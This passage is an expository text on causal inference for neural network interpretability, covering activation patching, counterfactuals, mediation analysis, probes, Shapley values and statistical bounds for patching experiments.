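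### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "counterfactual", which in many patching papers means an altered prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses it for prompts in which the researchers have swapped either the letter of the correct answer or its content. By Beckers's argument, running the model on such a prompt does show what it would have done if the prompt had been different. But that run alone doesn't show what any one component contributed. To find that out, the researchers have to copy activations from the run on one prompt into the run on the other.

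Bleher uses "counterfactual" in another sense, following Pearl's three steps but not overwriting any activations. To see what would happen if a group of neurons were less active, the method changes the input until they are, then runs the new input through the unchanged network. Bleher does this because setting neurons directly to zero can produce a combination of activations that no input would cause.

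Changing the input and patching a neuron can give very different answers. In the toy network with A = B = ReLU(X) and Y = 2A, changing the input from 3 to 1 lowers B from 3 to 1 and the output from 6 to 2. Patching B to 1 instead would leave the output at 6. Changing the input shows which neurons rise and fall together near a given input, whatever the reason. In Bleher's results for a small hand-built classifier, the strongest links run in both directions between neurons in the first layer and a neuron in a later one. A later neuron cannot affect an earlier one in this kind of network, so the backward links cannot be effects in Pearl's sense. Links in both directions may be useful for Bleher's purpose, which is to find groups of neurons that jointly represent a feature, but we cannot use them to predict what a patch would do.

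### Single prompts, averages and concepts

Whether Joshi and colleagues' objection succeeds depends on what a claim is about. It fails for claims about raw activations on one prompt, such as "on this prompt, with this head's output set to zero, the model would not have answered Paris". This is a level 3 claim, and running the patched network shows whether it is true. But it does not cover other prompts or other values of the head's output.

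For averages over prompts, the objection is partly right. The average output with A set to 1 is a level 2 quantity, and so is the difference between that and the average with A set to 0. In the XOR network this difference is zero. If a paper reports only the difference, readers can't tell whether changing A does nothing or reverses every answer.

The runs behind such an average usually contain more information than the average itself, because they include a patched and an unpatched result for each prompt. The share of prompts on which the output changes is 100% in the XOR network and 0% in the copying network. Computing this share requires both outcomes for each prompt, so it is a level 3 quantity even though it covers a set of prompts.

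Asiaee gives a formula for a common patching score that also combines several runs for each unit. It applies when a researcher runs a "clean" prompt, which gives the right answer, and a "corrupted" version, which does not, and then copies some activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. With g for how strongly the model favours the right answer, the score is

(g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr)

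The researcher calculates a score for each pair of prompts, counts scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1, and then takes the average. Suppose g is 0 in every corrupted run and 1 in every clean run. If patching gives a g of 0.5 on every pair, the average score is 0.5. If it gives 2 on half the pairs and −1 on the rest, the average g and the average score are both still 0.5, but half the patches work and half do harm. Averaging can hide this difference even when the researcher scores each pair separately, so it is worth reporting the distribution of scores across pairs.

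The objection is strongest for claims about concepts. Suppose someone claims that the model would have answered "Rome" if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. The tower's location is a high-level variable that does not appear in the network's file, so a researcher has to supply an alignment map specifying which activations count as "Rome". Many different vectors may qualify. If patching in one produces "Rome" and patching in another produces "Italy", there is no single answer to what the model would have said. The heart transplant example has the same problem, since its outcome depended on an unspecified surgeon.

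For claims like this, Joshi and colleagues are right that patching alone does not supply the structural model. They point out that a measured effect may depend on the patch's source, strength and method of insertion as well as on the variable of interest. These details are part of the intervention when the claim is about raw activations, but they are a source of error here because the claim is about the concept of location, not one vector from one Colosseum prompt. Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. A vector that reliably produces more refusals may combine several concepts, so its success does not show that the model has an internal variable for refusal.

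Much of the language in the pilot study belongs in this category. The claim that a layer "encodes" location is about a concept, and an exact answer to a question about raw activations doesn't establish it, however many prompts the researcher tries.

### Why the hierarchy theorem still holds

The causal hierarchy theorem implies that even a complete set of experiments generally leaves counterfactual questions open. The theorem does not cover investigators who have the model itself. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they can determine counterfactuals directly from the model, which is why four runs were enough to answer a counterfactual question in the XOR example.

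Ibeling and Icard treat each level as a projection of the one above. The model determines all level 3 probabilities, which determine all level 2 probabilities, which in turn determine level 1. Each step down can lose information, and the theorem concerns how hard it is to recover. A researcher who has the weights and chooses the inputs still has that information, so they don't need to recover it.

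Even if researchers who patch a network reason from experimental data, the results of runs, rather than from its weights, those data include the input of each run, whereas the data from the trial did not include U. If we count the input as an observed variable, every level 2 probability that fixes both the input and A is 0 or 1 in a deterministic network. In the XOR network, for instance, P(Y=1 | do(A=1, U=0)) is 1. Any rival model that matches these probabilities must give the same output as the network for each combination of input and A, with no variation between units. It must therefore also agree with the network about every counterfactual, so level 3 collapses to level 2 here.

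The theorem allows for this because collapse is rare only among models drawn at random, and such a draw will almost never produce a model whose probabilities are all exactly 0 or 1. Engineers write neural networks as programs with no noise, or with noise they can switch off, rather than drawing them at random, so these networks are among the theorem's rare exceptions.

The researcher still needs to know that there is no noise, and the runs alone cannot prove it. Ibeling and Icard's result applies to this assumption as it does to others that would let us infer counterfactuals from experiments. The researcher can rule out a hidden random step that changes the output once in a billion runs by reading the program, but not by getting the same output from a million reruns.

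### Counting what experiments can only bound

The practical gain is easiest to see with a quantity called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For a cause A and an outcome Y, it is the share of units for which Y would be 1 with A set to 1 and 0 with A set to 0:

PNS = P(Y_{A=1}=1, Y_{A=0}=0)

Suppose experiments show that P(Y=1) is 0.7 under do(A=1) and 0.4 under do(A=0). Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that these two numbers limit the PNS as follows:

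max[0, P(Y_{A=1}=1) − P(Y_{A=0}=1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y_{A=1}=1), P(Y_{A=0}=0)]

The lower limit is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the upper limit is 0.6, the smaller of 0.7 and 0.6. These limits can't be narrower because each unit must be one of four types, and several mixtures of the types fit the experiments equally well.

| Type of unit | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS | A case in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 only if A = 1 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
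| Y = 1 only if A = 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Y = 1 either way | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Y = 0 either way | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Total with Y = 1 under do(A=1) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total with Y = 1 under do(A=0) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With patients, no experiment can tell the columns apart. Tian and Pearl note that the joint event in the definition can never be observed. The limits are still the best available without further assumptions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) starts from them and uses partial knowledge of the causal graph to narrow them. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) compares ways of learning about a causal effect. One option it lists is the PNS of physical activity for diabetes, which it labels an assumption, whereas the other options are trials that someone could run.

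In a network, the researcher runs each of the 100 prompts twice, once with A set to 1 and once with A set to 0. If the output equals A in both runs for 45 prompts, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) for the 100 prompts is 0.45. The same 200 runs also show that setting A to 1 instead of 0 changes the output from 1 to 0 on 15 prompts. A researcher who had only the average output under each setting could not know that such prompts existed.

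Epidemiologists often assume monotonicity, which means that changing A from 0 to 1 never changes Y from 1 to 0. If this assumption held in the example, the PNS would be exactly 0.3. Tian and Pearl show that experimental data are enough to determine the PNS under monotonicity, but we can't tell from an average effect of 30 percentage points whether the assumption is true. We can test it on every prompt with paired runs, and it is false in the last column of the table.

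Tian and Pearl define two related quantities that match two ways of patching. The probability of necessity is the share of cases with A and Y both 1 in which Y would have been 0 if A had been 0. The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with A and Y both 0 in which Y would have been 1 if A had been 1. Lawyers care about the probability of necessity when they ask whether a claimant would have fallen ill without exposure to a chemical. Experiments alone put no limits on either quantity, because both refer to the value A would have taken without intervention.

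If there is no confounding, the figures of 0.7 and 0.4 put the probability of necessity between 0.3/0.7 (43%) and 0.6/0.7 (86%). Courts have often held someone responsible only if the exposure at least doubled the risk. Here the risk rises by a factor of only 1.75, so a claim would fail that test even though the probability of necessity might be well over one half.

For a network, a researcher can find the prompts on which A and Y are both 1, set A to 0, and count how often Y changes. This applies Joshi and colleagues' single-prompt test of necessity to many prompts. Setting A to 1 on prompts where both are 0, and counting again, gives the probability of sufficiency. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes patching as a way to find components that are "necessary (or sufficient)" for a behaviour, but its procedure copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one,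 which tests sufficiency. Testing necessity means patching from the corrupted run into the clean one.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose a network gives the right answer only if A and another component, C, are both 1, and that both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring A in the corrupted run does not recover the right answer, because C is still 0, but removing A from the clean run loses it. A researcher who only tried restoring components one at a time would conclude that A did not matter. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions, and in a deterministic network the second direction requires one more run per prompt.

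## Which identification tools does patching make unnecessary?

Researchers use most identification tools to infer the effect of setting a variable from observational data. A patch sets the variable, so a researcher who can patch rarely needs these tools.

| Tool | Problem it solves with patients | Use that remains with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Treated and untreated patients differ in other ways | Choosing a fair sample of prompts |
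| Back-door adjustment | A recorded confounder affects treatment and outcome | Weighting different kinds of prompt |
| Front-door adjustment | The confounder is unrecorded, but a mediator is recorded | Testing whether one component carries a whole effect |
| Instrumental variables | Investigators can only encourage a treatment | None for activations |
| Do-calculus | Nobody can run the experiment | Showing that some patches cannot matter |
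| Sensitivity analysis | A hidden confounder may explain the result | None for hidden confounders |
| Monotonicity | Nobody sees both outcomes for one patient | A pattern to check, prompt by prompt |
| Cross-world independence | Nobody sees a mediator's value under another treatment | None |
| Causal discovery | The causal graph is unknown | Suggesting graphs of high-level variables |

Randomization makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. In a patching experiment, both groups consist of the same prompts, so they are exactly alike. Random assignment would matter only if the researcher patched half the prompts and left the other half alone.

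Our analysis of the hospital records was an example of back-door adjustment. A back-door path is a route between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, as in treatment ← severity → recovery. Comparing patients of equal severity blocks this path. A patch cuts the arrow into the treatment, so no back-door path remains. However, if a patch raises the probability of the right answer by 10 percentage points on short prompts and 30 on long ones, its average effect still depends on the mix of short and long prompts the researcher cares about.

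Front-door adjustment deals with confounders that nobody recorded. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. An investigator who has measured tar, M, can combine the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer:

P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ_m P(M=m | X=x) Σ_x′ P(Y | M=m, X=x′) · P(X=x′)

This works only if the gene doesn't separately influence tar and smoking has no other route to cancer. In a network, the researcher can test for other routes by changing the input while holding M at its old value. If the output stays the same, no net effect bypasses M for that pair of inputs.

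An instrumental variable, such as a randomly mailed invitation to a clinic, changes who gets a treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. If the invitation raises uptake by 20 percentage points and recovery by 4, the treatment raises recovery by 4/0.2 = 20 points among people who get treated because of the invitation. The calculation also assumes monotonicity, which here means that the invitation discourages nobody from getting treated. A patched activation takes the chosen value on every run, so there is no partial uptake to correct for.

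The do-calculus is Pearl's set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. If the rewriting removes every "do", an investigator can compute the answer from observational data. Running a patched network evaluates the "do" directly, so the rewriting is unnecessary. One of the rules can still save some work, because it implies that an intervention has no effect on variables it has no causal path to. In a typical language model, patching a later token cannot change the prediction at an earlier one.

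In a sensitivity analysis, an investigator assumes various strengths of hidden confounding and recalculates the effect under each. This is unnecessary for a network whose every equation is known, because it has no hidden confounders. Researchers should still check whether a result changes with the choice of prompts or the source of the patch, but that check does not address hidden confounding.

### Mediation and the cross-world assumption

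Mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Researchers often want to know, for example, how much of the effect of changing a prompt passes through a particular attention head. Patching has its largest advantage over experiments on people in this kind of analysis.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. Let X be the drug, M the aspirin and Y recovery. M(x) is the aspirin a patient would take under treatment x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome with the treatment set to x and the aspirin set to m.

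The controlled direct effect, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), is the effect of the drug when everyone takes the same amount of aspirin. Experimenters can estimate its average by randomizing both the drug and the aspirin. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant cannot switch off the direct route from drug to recovery. Pearl's solution was to imagine withholding the drug but giving each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. This defines the natural indirect effect:

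NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The natural direct effect comes from giving the drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the level they would have taken without it:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

No trial can produce Y(0, M(1)). Investigators can find out how much aspirin a patient would take with the drug only by giving them the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Pearl credits the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland with observing that measuring this outcome would require testing the same people twice. Two separate groups are not enough, even when randomized.

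To see how much this leaves open, suppose nobody takes aspirin without the drug, but half of patients would take it with the drug. Everyone on the drug recovers, with or without aspirin. Without the drug, aspirin would cure only half of patients. The table shows three populations that fit this description, in percentages of patients.

| Takes aspirin if given the drug | Aspirin alone would cure | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
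|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Natural indirect effect (percentage points) | | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Every trial would give the same results in all three populations. One trial can show which patients take aspirin when given the drug, and another can show which patients aspirin cures without the drug, but no trial can show both for the same patient.

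Epidemiologists usually settle the matter by assuming cross-world independence:

Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x′)

In words, the outcome a patient would have under one treatment, with the mediator set to m, is statistically independent of the mediator value they would have under the other treatment. This selects population 3. In general it gives the mediation formula, in which experiments can supply every term on the right:

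E[Y(x, M(x′))] = Σ_m E[Y(x, m)] · P(M(x′)=m)

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that experimenters cannot enforce this independence or refute it with data. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still calls it the most controversial of the independence assumptions behind these effects.

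The cross-world assumption can fail even when there is no ordinary confounding. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by making people walk faster. A gene slows walking in people who don't have the operation and worsens scarring in people who do. The gene does not confound walking speed and quality of life within either group, but it links the speed a patient would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with it. In one of their simulations, the natural direct effect on the probability of a high quality of life was −5.5 percentage points, while the mediation formula gave −1.7. Without the cross-world assumption, the data were compatible with any effect from −42.4 to +56.6 points.

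In ordinary activation patching, the researcher runs the model on x′, records M, and pastes it into the run on x. The output is Y(x, M(x′)), a quantity that no trial can produce. If the patients in the table were pairs of prompts, three runs per pair would show which population was real. Andrews and Didelez mention that checking the assumption in people would take a crossover trial in which everything returned to its starting state between treatments. A network meets this condition because a forward pass leaves its weights unchanged.

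Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in language models, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. In their example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this increase passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it had for "man". They also patched attention heads this way, using other sentences. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 heads had as much effect as patching all 144.

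Vig and colleagues noted that Holland's fundamental problem does not arise here, because they could produce the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with making causal methods more popular in interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the vocabulary of mediation, describing causal intervention as a way to verify that components are mediators between inputs and outputs.

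Not every patch measures a natural indirect effect. Pearl's definition requires the value that M takes on x′, whereas Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect for any replacement value, including zero. Patching in values from randomly chosen prompts measures another quantity, which some epidemiologists use and call the "interventional indirect effect". They imagine drawing each patient's mediator at random from its distribution under the other treatment, which avoids the cross-world assumption. In the aspirin example, this means giving aspirin to a random half of patients, and the effect is 25 points in all three populations. A researcher who patches from random prompts would also get 25 points for all three and miss the difference between them.

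Direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect, even when they are computed exactly. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works for this patient only with aspirin. The drug cures the patient, but its natural direct effect is zero because it does nothing without aspirin. Its natural indirect effect is also zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly added up to the total for attention heads in GPT-2, but that the indirect effects of separate neurons did not add up to their joint effect. In the small version of GPT-2, the separate neurons' effects summed to 4.0, whereas patching all the neurons at once gave 112.3.

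Patching also works in cases where epidemiologists can't identify natural effects even after recording every relevant variable. Suppose the drug changes a variable L, which then affects both the mediator and the outcome. According to Andrews and Didelez, the natural effects are then generally not identified, even if L is measured, because the value of L that a patient would have with the drug is related to the value they would have without it. Most components of a language model, treated as mediators, have such an L, since earlier layers feed into both the component and everything after it. Patching still works because the value pasted into M already reflects L on x′, and the rest of the run uses L on x.

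Researchers can also measure the effect along a single path. In a network with L = X, M = L + X and Y = L + M, the output is 3 when X = 1. If we set L to 3, its value for X = 3, then M becomes 4 and the output rises to 7. To measure only the effect along X → L → M → Y, we use L = 3 when computing M but L = 1 when computing Y. M is again 4, but the output is 5. Pearl showed that population data do not generally identify the effect along this path, even without hidden confounders. In a network, path patching measures it with one modified run.

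### Could we learn the same things without patching?

Someone who had complete records of a network's ordinary runs, but could not patch it, would often be worse off than an epidemiologist. In the toy network with A = B = ReLU(X) and Y = 2A, the input X confounds B and Y. The obvious remedy is to adjust for it:

P(Y | do(B=3)) = Σ_x P(Y | B=3, X=x) · P(X=x)

For x = 1, the formula requires the output on runs with X = 1 and B = 3. No such runs exist because B is always 1 when X is 1, so positivity fails and the formula is undefined.

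More data would not help, because each input allows only one value of B. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish treatments that happen to be missing from a subgroup in the sample from treatments that cannot occur in it. A larger sample may supply the first kind but not the second. Investigators can instead restrict the study to subgroups in which every treatment is possible, but here there are none. Zivich and colleagues note that if no subgroup is usable, the data identify only the average outcome under the treatments people actually received. In the toy network, that is the average output on ordinary runs, 4.

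A statistical model fitted to the network's runs can't determine how changing B alone would affect Y. A and B are equal in every run, so Y = 2A, Y = 2B and Y = A + B all fit perfectly, but they predict different values of Y after the change.

The front-door formula fails in the same way. It requires every value of the mediator to occur with every value of X, but X determines the mediator in a deterministic network.

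We could adjust for less than the whole input, such as a prompt's topic. B could then vary within a topic, but whatever made it vary might also change the output by other routes. Adjustment could still work if some set of other activations blocked every back-door path without determining B. In a large network, this might require finding runs that matched on thousands of activations but differed in B.

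Causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer a causal graph from patterns of correlation, also have trouble with determinism. One of the best known, the PC algorithm, starts by linking every pair of variables and deletes a link when the two variables are independent given some of the others. This relies on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a counterexample, X → Y → Z with Y an exact function of X. Once we know X, learning Y adds no information about Z, so the algorithm can delete the real link between Y and Z.

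The toy network is an extreme case because X, A, B and Y all determine one another, so conditioning on any one of them makes the other three constant. Any two of the variables are therefore independent given a third, which leads the PC algorithm to remove links that exist. Depending on the order of its tests, it could finish with only a link between B and Y, which the network does not have.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists XOR relations as another cause of such failures. If A and U are independent fair coins and Y = A XOR U, then Y is uncorrelated with each coin, so the algorithm deletes both links.

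Some discovery methods allow for deterministic relations, but they need other assumptions. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) assumes that effects along different paths do not cancel out, because exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn independently from continuous distributions. Training does not choose a network's weights that way. A researcher with the weights also already has the graph of the activations. Discovery methods could still be useful for forming hypotheses about how high-level variables relate, which patching could then test.

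### Why probes are still confounded

Correlations between a network's activations are confounded even if we know every equation in the network. The activations all depend on the same input, and many also share causes in earlier layers. Joshi and colleagues give the example of activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. If so, changing the activations might not affect whether the model refuses.

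A probe's accuracy can also come from a different property than the one it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a hypothetical probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. The activations might encode only which word it is, and the probe could have learned which words are usually nouns. This mistake is about what the activations represent, so it could arise even if the network used them.

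Probing and intervention can pick out largely different features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The paper analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few active features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on the probe list and 1% for random features.

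Probes can also miss activations that affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens covering the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer. Probe accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to where to patch, and patching only where probes were accurate would have missed the effect in the middle layers.

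### Are a model's inputs set or seen?

The difference between setting a variable and observing it also matters for a model's inputs. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide credit for a prediction among the input features. A feature's Shapley value is the change in expected output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The calculation requires a rule for handling the features not yet added.

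The conditional average takes the values of the features not yet added from cases that match the features already added, while the marginal average takes them from all cases. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two using a model that has two inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 1/2 above average.

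Under the conditional rule, adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because cases with x₂ = 1 also have x₁ = 1. Adding it after x₁ changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/4, even though the model's output doesn't depend on it. Under the marginal rule, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2. x₂ is like neuron B in the toy network.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is right because it matches an intervention. If T is the set of features already added,

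E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where X_rest has its usual distribution. They separate a person's real attributes from the numbers someone enters into the program. Entering a different age does not change the person's income, even if age and income are related in the world. Only the entered numbers affect the output, so we don't need to know how the real attributes affect one another.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top-ranked ones to their averages. This lowered the predicted risk much more with the marginal rule's ranking than with the conditional rule's, so the marginal rule would be more useful to an applicant seeking the model's approval. They also used gene measurements from leukemia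 patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional rule recovered more of those 40 genes because it shared credit among correlated genes, including some that the model had ignored.

Rozenfeld sides with Janzing and colleagues in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024). He shows that the conditional rule amounts to assuming that correlated features cause one another. He concedes that the marginal rule can feed the model impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driver's licence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional rule in risk management for this reason, and that other researchers have proposed averaging only over realistic combinations. Patched activations raise a similar concern.

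Janzing and colleagues are right about explaining a model, and Chen and colleagues agree that the marginal rule is best for most such purposes. In the gene example, however, the model is only a tool for studying the disease. Sharing credit among correlated genes can produce a better list of candidates for further experiments, but it does not show which genes affect the response. In the simulation, the researchers could check the list only because they had chosen the 40 genes themselves.

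## What must still be estimated when every single effect is exact?

Patching removes confounding but not sampling error. Repeating a patch on the same prompts gives the same result, so a single effect has no margin of error. But most published claims cover a whole class of prompts, and the researchers have run only some of them, so the effect across the class must still be estimated.

Asiaee writes such a claim as an average over two distributions:

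θ = E[s(x, i)], with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

D is the distribution of inputs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and s(x, i) is a score between 0 and 1 for the run on input x under intervention i. If the researcher always patches the same heads, Π assigns probability 1 to that intervention. If the researcher patches a random selection of heads each time, Π gives the probability of each selection. Every s(x, i) is exact, and θ is uncertain only because nobody has run every combination of input and intervention.

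Occasionally a researcher can test every prompt in a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model behind a behaviour, includes an arithmetic task built from every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers, about 75,000 questions in all. A researcher who ran a patch on all of them would know its average effect on that list exactly and need no confidence interval, but would not know its effect on questions with three-digit numbers. Most tasks have an unlimited number of possible prompts, so the researcher has to sample.

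### Choosing the score

A common choice for s is the recovery score introduced earlier:

(g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr)

Here g measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. It is often a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The table shows two invented pairs of prompts.

| Pair | g_corr | g_clean | g_patch | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
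| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −3 |

The average recovery score is −1.125. With Asiaee's limits of 0 and 1 on each score, the average is 0.375. Dividing the total change from patching (2.7) by the total gap between the clean and corrupted runs (4.1) gives 0.66. All three figures are exact summaries of the same runs, but they measure different quantities, so more data would not make them agree. A paper therefore has to state which one it is estimating.

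Pair 2 causes the trouble because its clean and corrupted runs barely differ, which makes the denominator tiny. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found this problem in practice with circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They fixed everything outside a circuit at its corrupted values, divided the remaining change in the model's behaviour by the full change, and measured how far the ratio was from 1. On a verb agreement task in GPT-2 Small, most sentences from one template had ratios close to 1, but one sentence's ratio was off by about 20. Such extreme ratios usually came from sentences on which the full model's behaviour hardly changed. Without the division, the errors on those sentences tended to be smaller than on others.

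The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. In indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues point out in the MIB paper that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. That is a narrower ability than producing the right name.

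### How many runs are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from the true average. To get within a margin ε, with at most a probability δ of being wrong, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.689/0.005, or 738 patched runs, each on a separately drawn pair of prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. Because the formula holds for any distribution of scores, it often gives a larger number than necessary.

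Suppose the researcher wants to test each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. If each head's interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, about seven of the 144 could miss, and the effects of the heads that look most important are especially likely to be overestimated. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of heads. This raises the requirement to 1,732 runs per head, or about 249,000 in total, although all the heads can share the same 1,732 pairs of prompts.

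These numbers apply only if the researcher chooses n beforehand. In practice, people watch the average as the runs come in and stop when it looks convincing, which gives them many chances to stop when the average is misleading by luck. A confidence sequence allows for this by giving an interval after every run, with at most a 5% probability that any of these intervals ever misses the true average. Asiaee's simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality at every n and divides the 5% across all values of n. This widens the intervals, so the margin after 738 runs is about 0.11 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs.

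Another version works like a series of bets and usually needs far fewer runs. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. After n runs, the gambler has

K = (1 + λ₁(s₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(s₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(sₙ − m))

where λ is the size of each bet, chosen before seeing the next score. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher can therefore rule out any m against which the gambler does reach 20. Suppose every score is 1 and λ stays at 0.5. The money bet against m = 0.9 grows by 5% per run and passes 20 after 62 runs. The Hoeffding version would need 889 runs to rule out 0.9. Betting helps most when the scores vary little, because Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of their consistency.

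### Asiaee's experiments

Asiaee tried both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Asiaee built abstractions, here smaller networks that kept only some of these neurons, and checked whether they responded to internal changes as the original did. In each trial, Asiaee ran the original and a smaller network on one image, swapped in the values that some of the retained neurons had on a second image, and recorded whether the two networks then predicted the same digit.

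One abstraction kept 256 neurons and used learned weighted sums to make up for the missing ones. It agreed with the original in 98.4% of trials when each retained neuron had a 10% chance of a swap, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A second abstraction, which simply kept the 256 neurons with the most variable activations, agreed in 99.0% and 68.9% of trials. The two look about equally good under mild swaps, but under heavy swaps the second is clearly better and neither is reliable, so a researcher's conclusion depends on which swaps they test. Running more trials can't settle which swap probability to use, because that probability is part of Π and therefore part of the claim.

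The type of interval can also change the conclusion. With heavy swaps, the abstraction with weighted sums beat one that kept 256 random neurons by 3.3 percentage points. The Hoeffding interval had a margin of 6.7 points, so the difference could have been chance. The betting interval had a margin of only 1.6 points and excluded zero.

In a second experiment, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Restoring the heads' clean activations in the corrupted run gave average recovery scores between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 runs, the Hoeffding margin was about 0.07, too wide to distinguish any of the circuits. The betting margin was about 0.005, narrow enough to separate the 7-head circuit (0.959) from the 13-head circuit (0.972). The 3-head circuit scored 0.964, only 0.008 less than the 13-head circuit.

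Researchers often want to concentrate on interventions that are likely to fail, which distorts the average unless they correct for it. Suppose 90% of the interventions in Π never fail and the other 10% fail half the time, so the true failure rate is 5%. A researcher who draws both kinds equally often will see failures in 25% of runs. She can correct this by multiplying each result by an importance weight, which is the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the sampling she used. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the safe interventions and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the risky ones, and the weighted failure rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. Asiaee draws a fixed share of the interventions from Π itself, which stops any weight from becoming very large.

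This kind of adaptive sampling did not save many runs. Confirming that one good abstraction agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took 131 runs with adaptive sampling and 64 without. Showing that a poor abstraction fell below 70% took a median of 118 runs with the best adaptive method and 88 without, although the adaptive method needed fewer runs in three of the five matched comparisons. Adaptive sampling is mainly useful because it lets researchers look for failures and still get an unbiased average.

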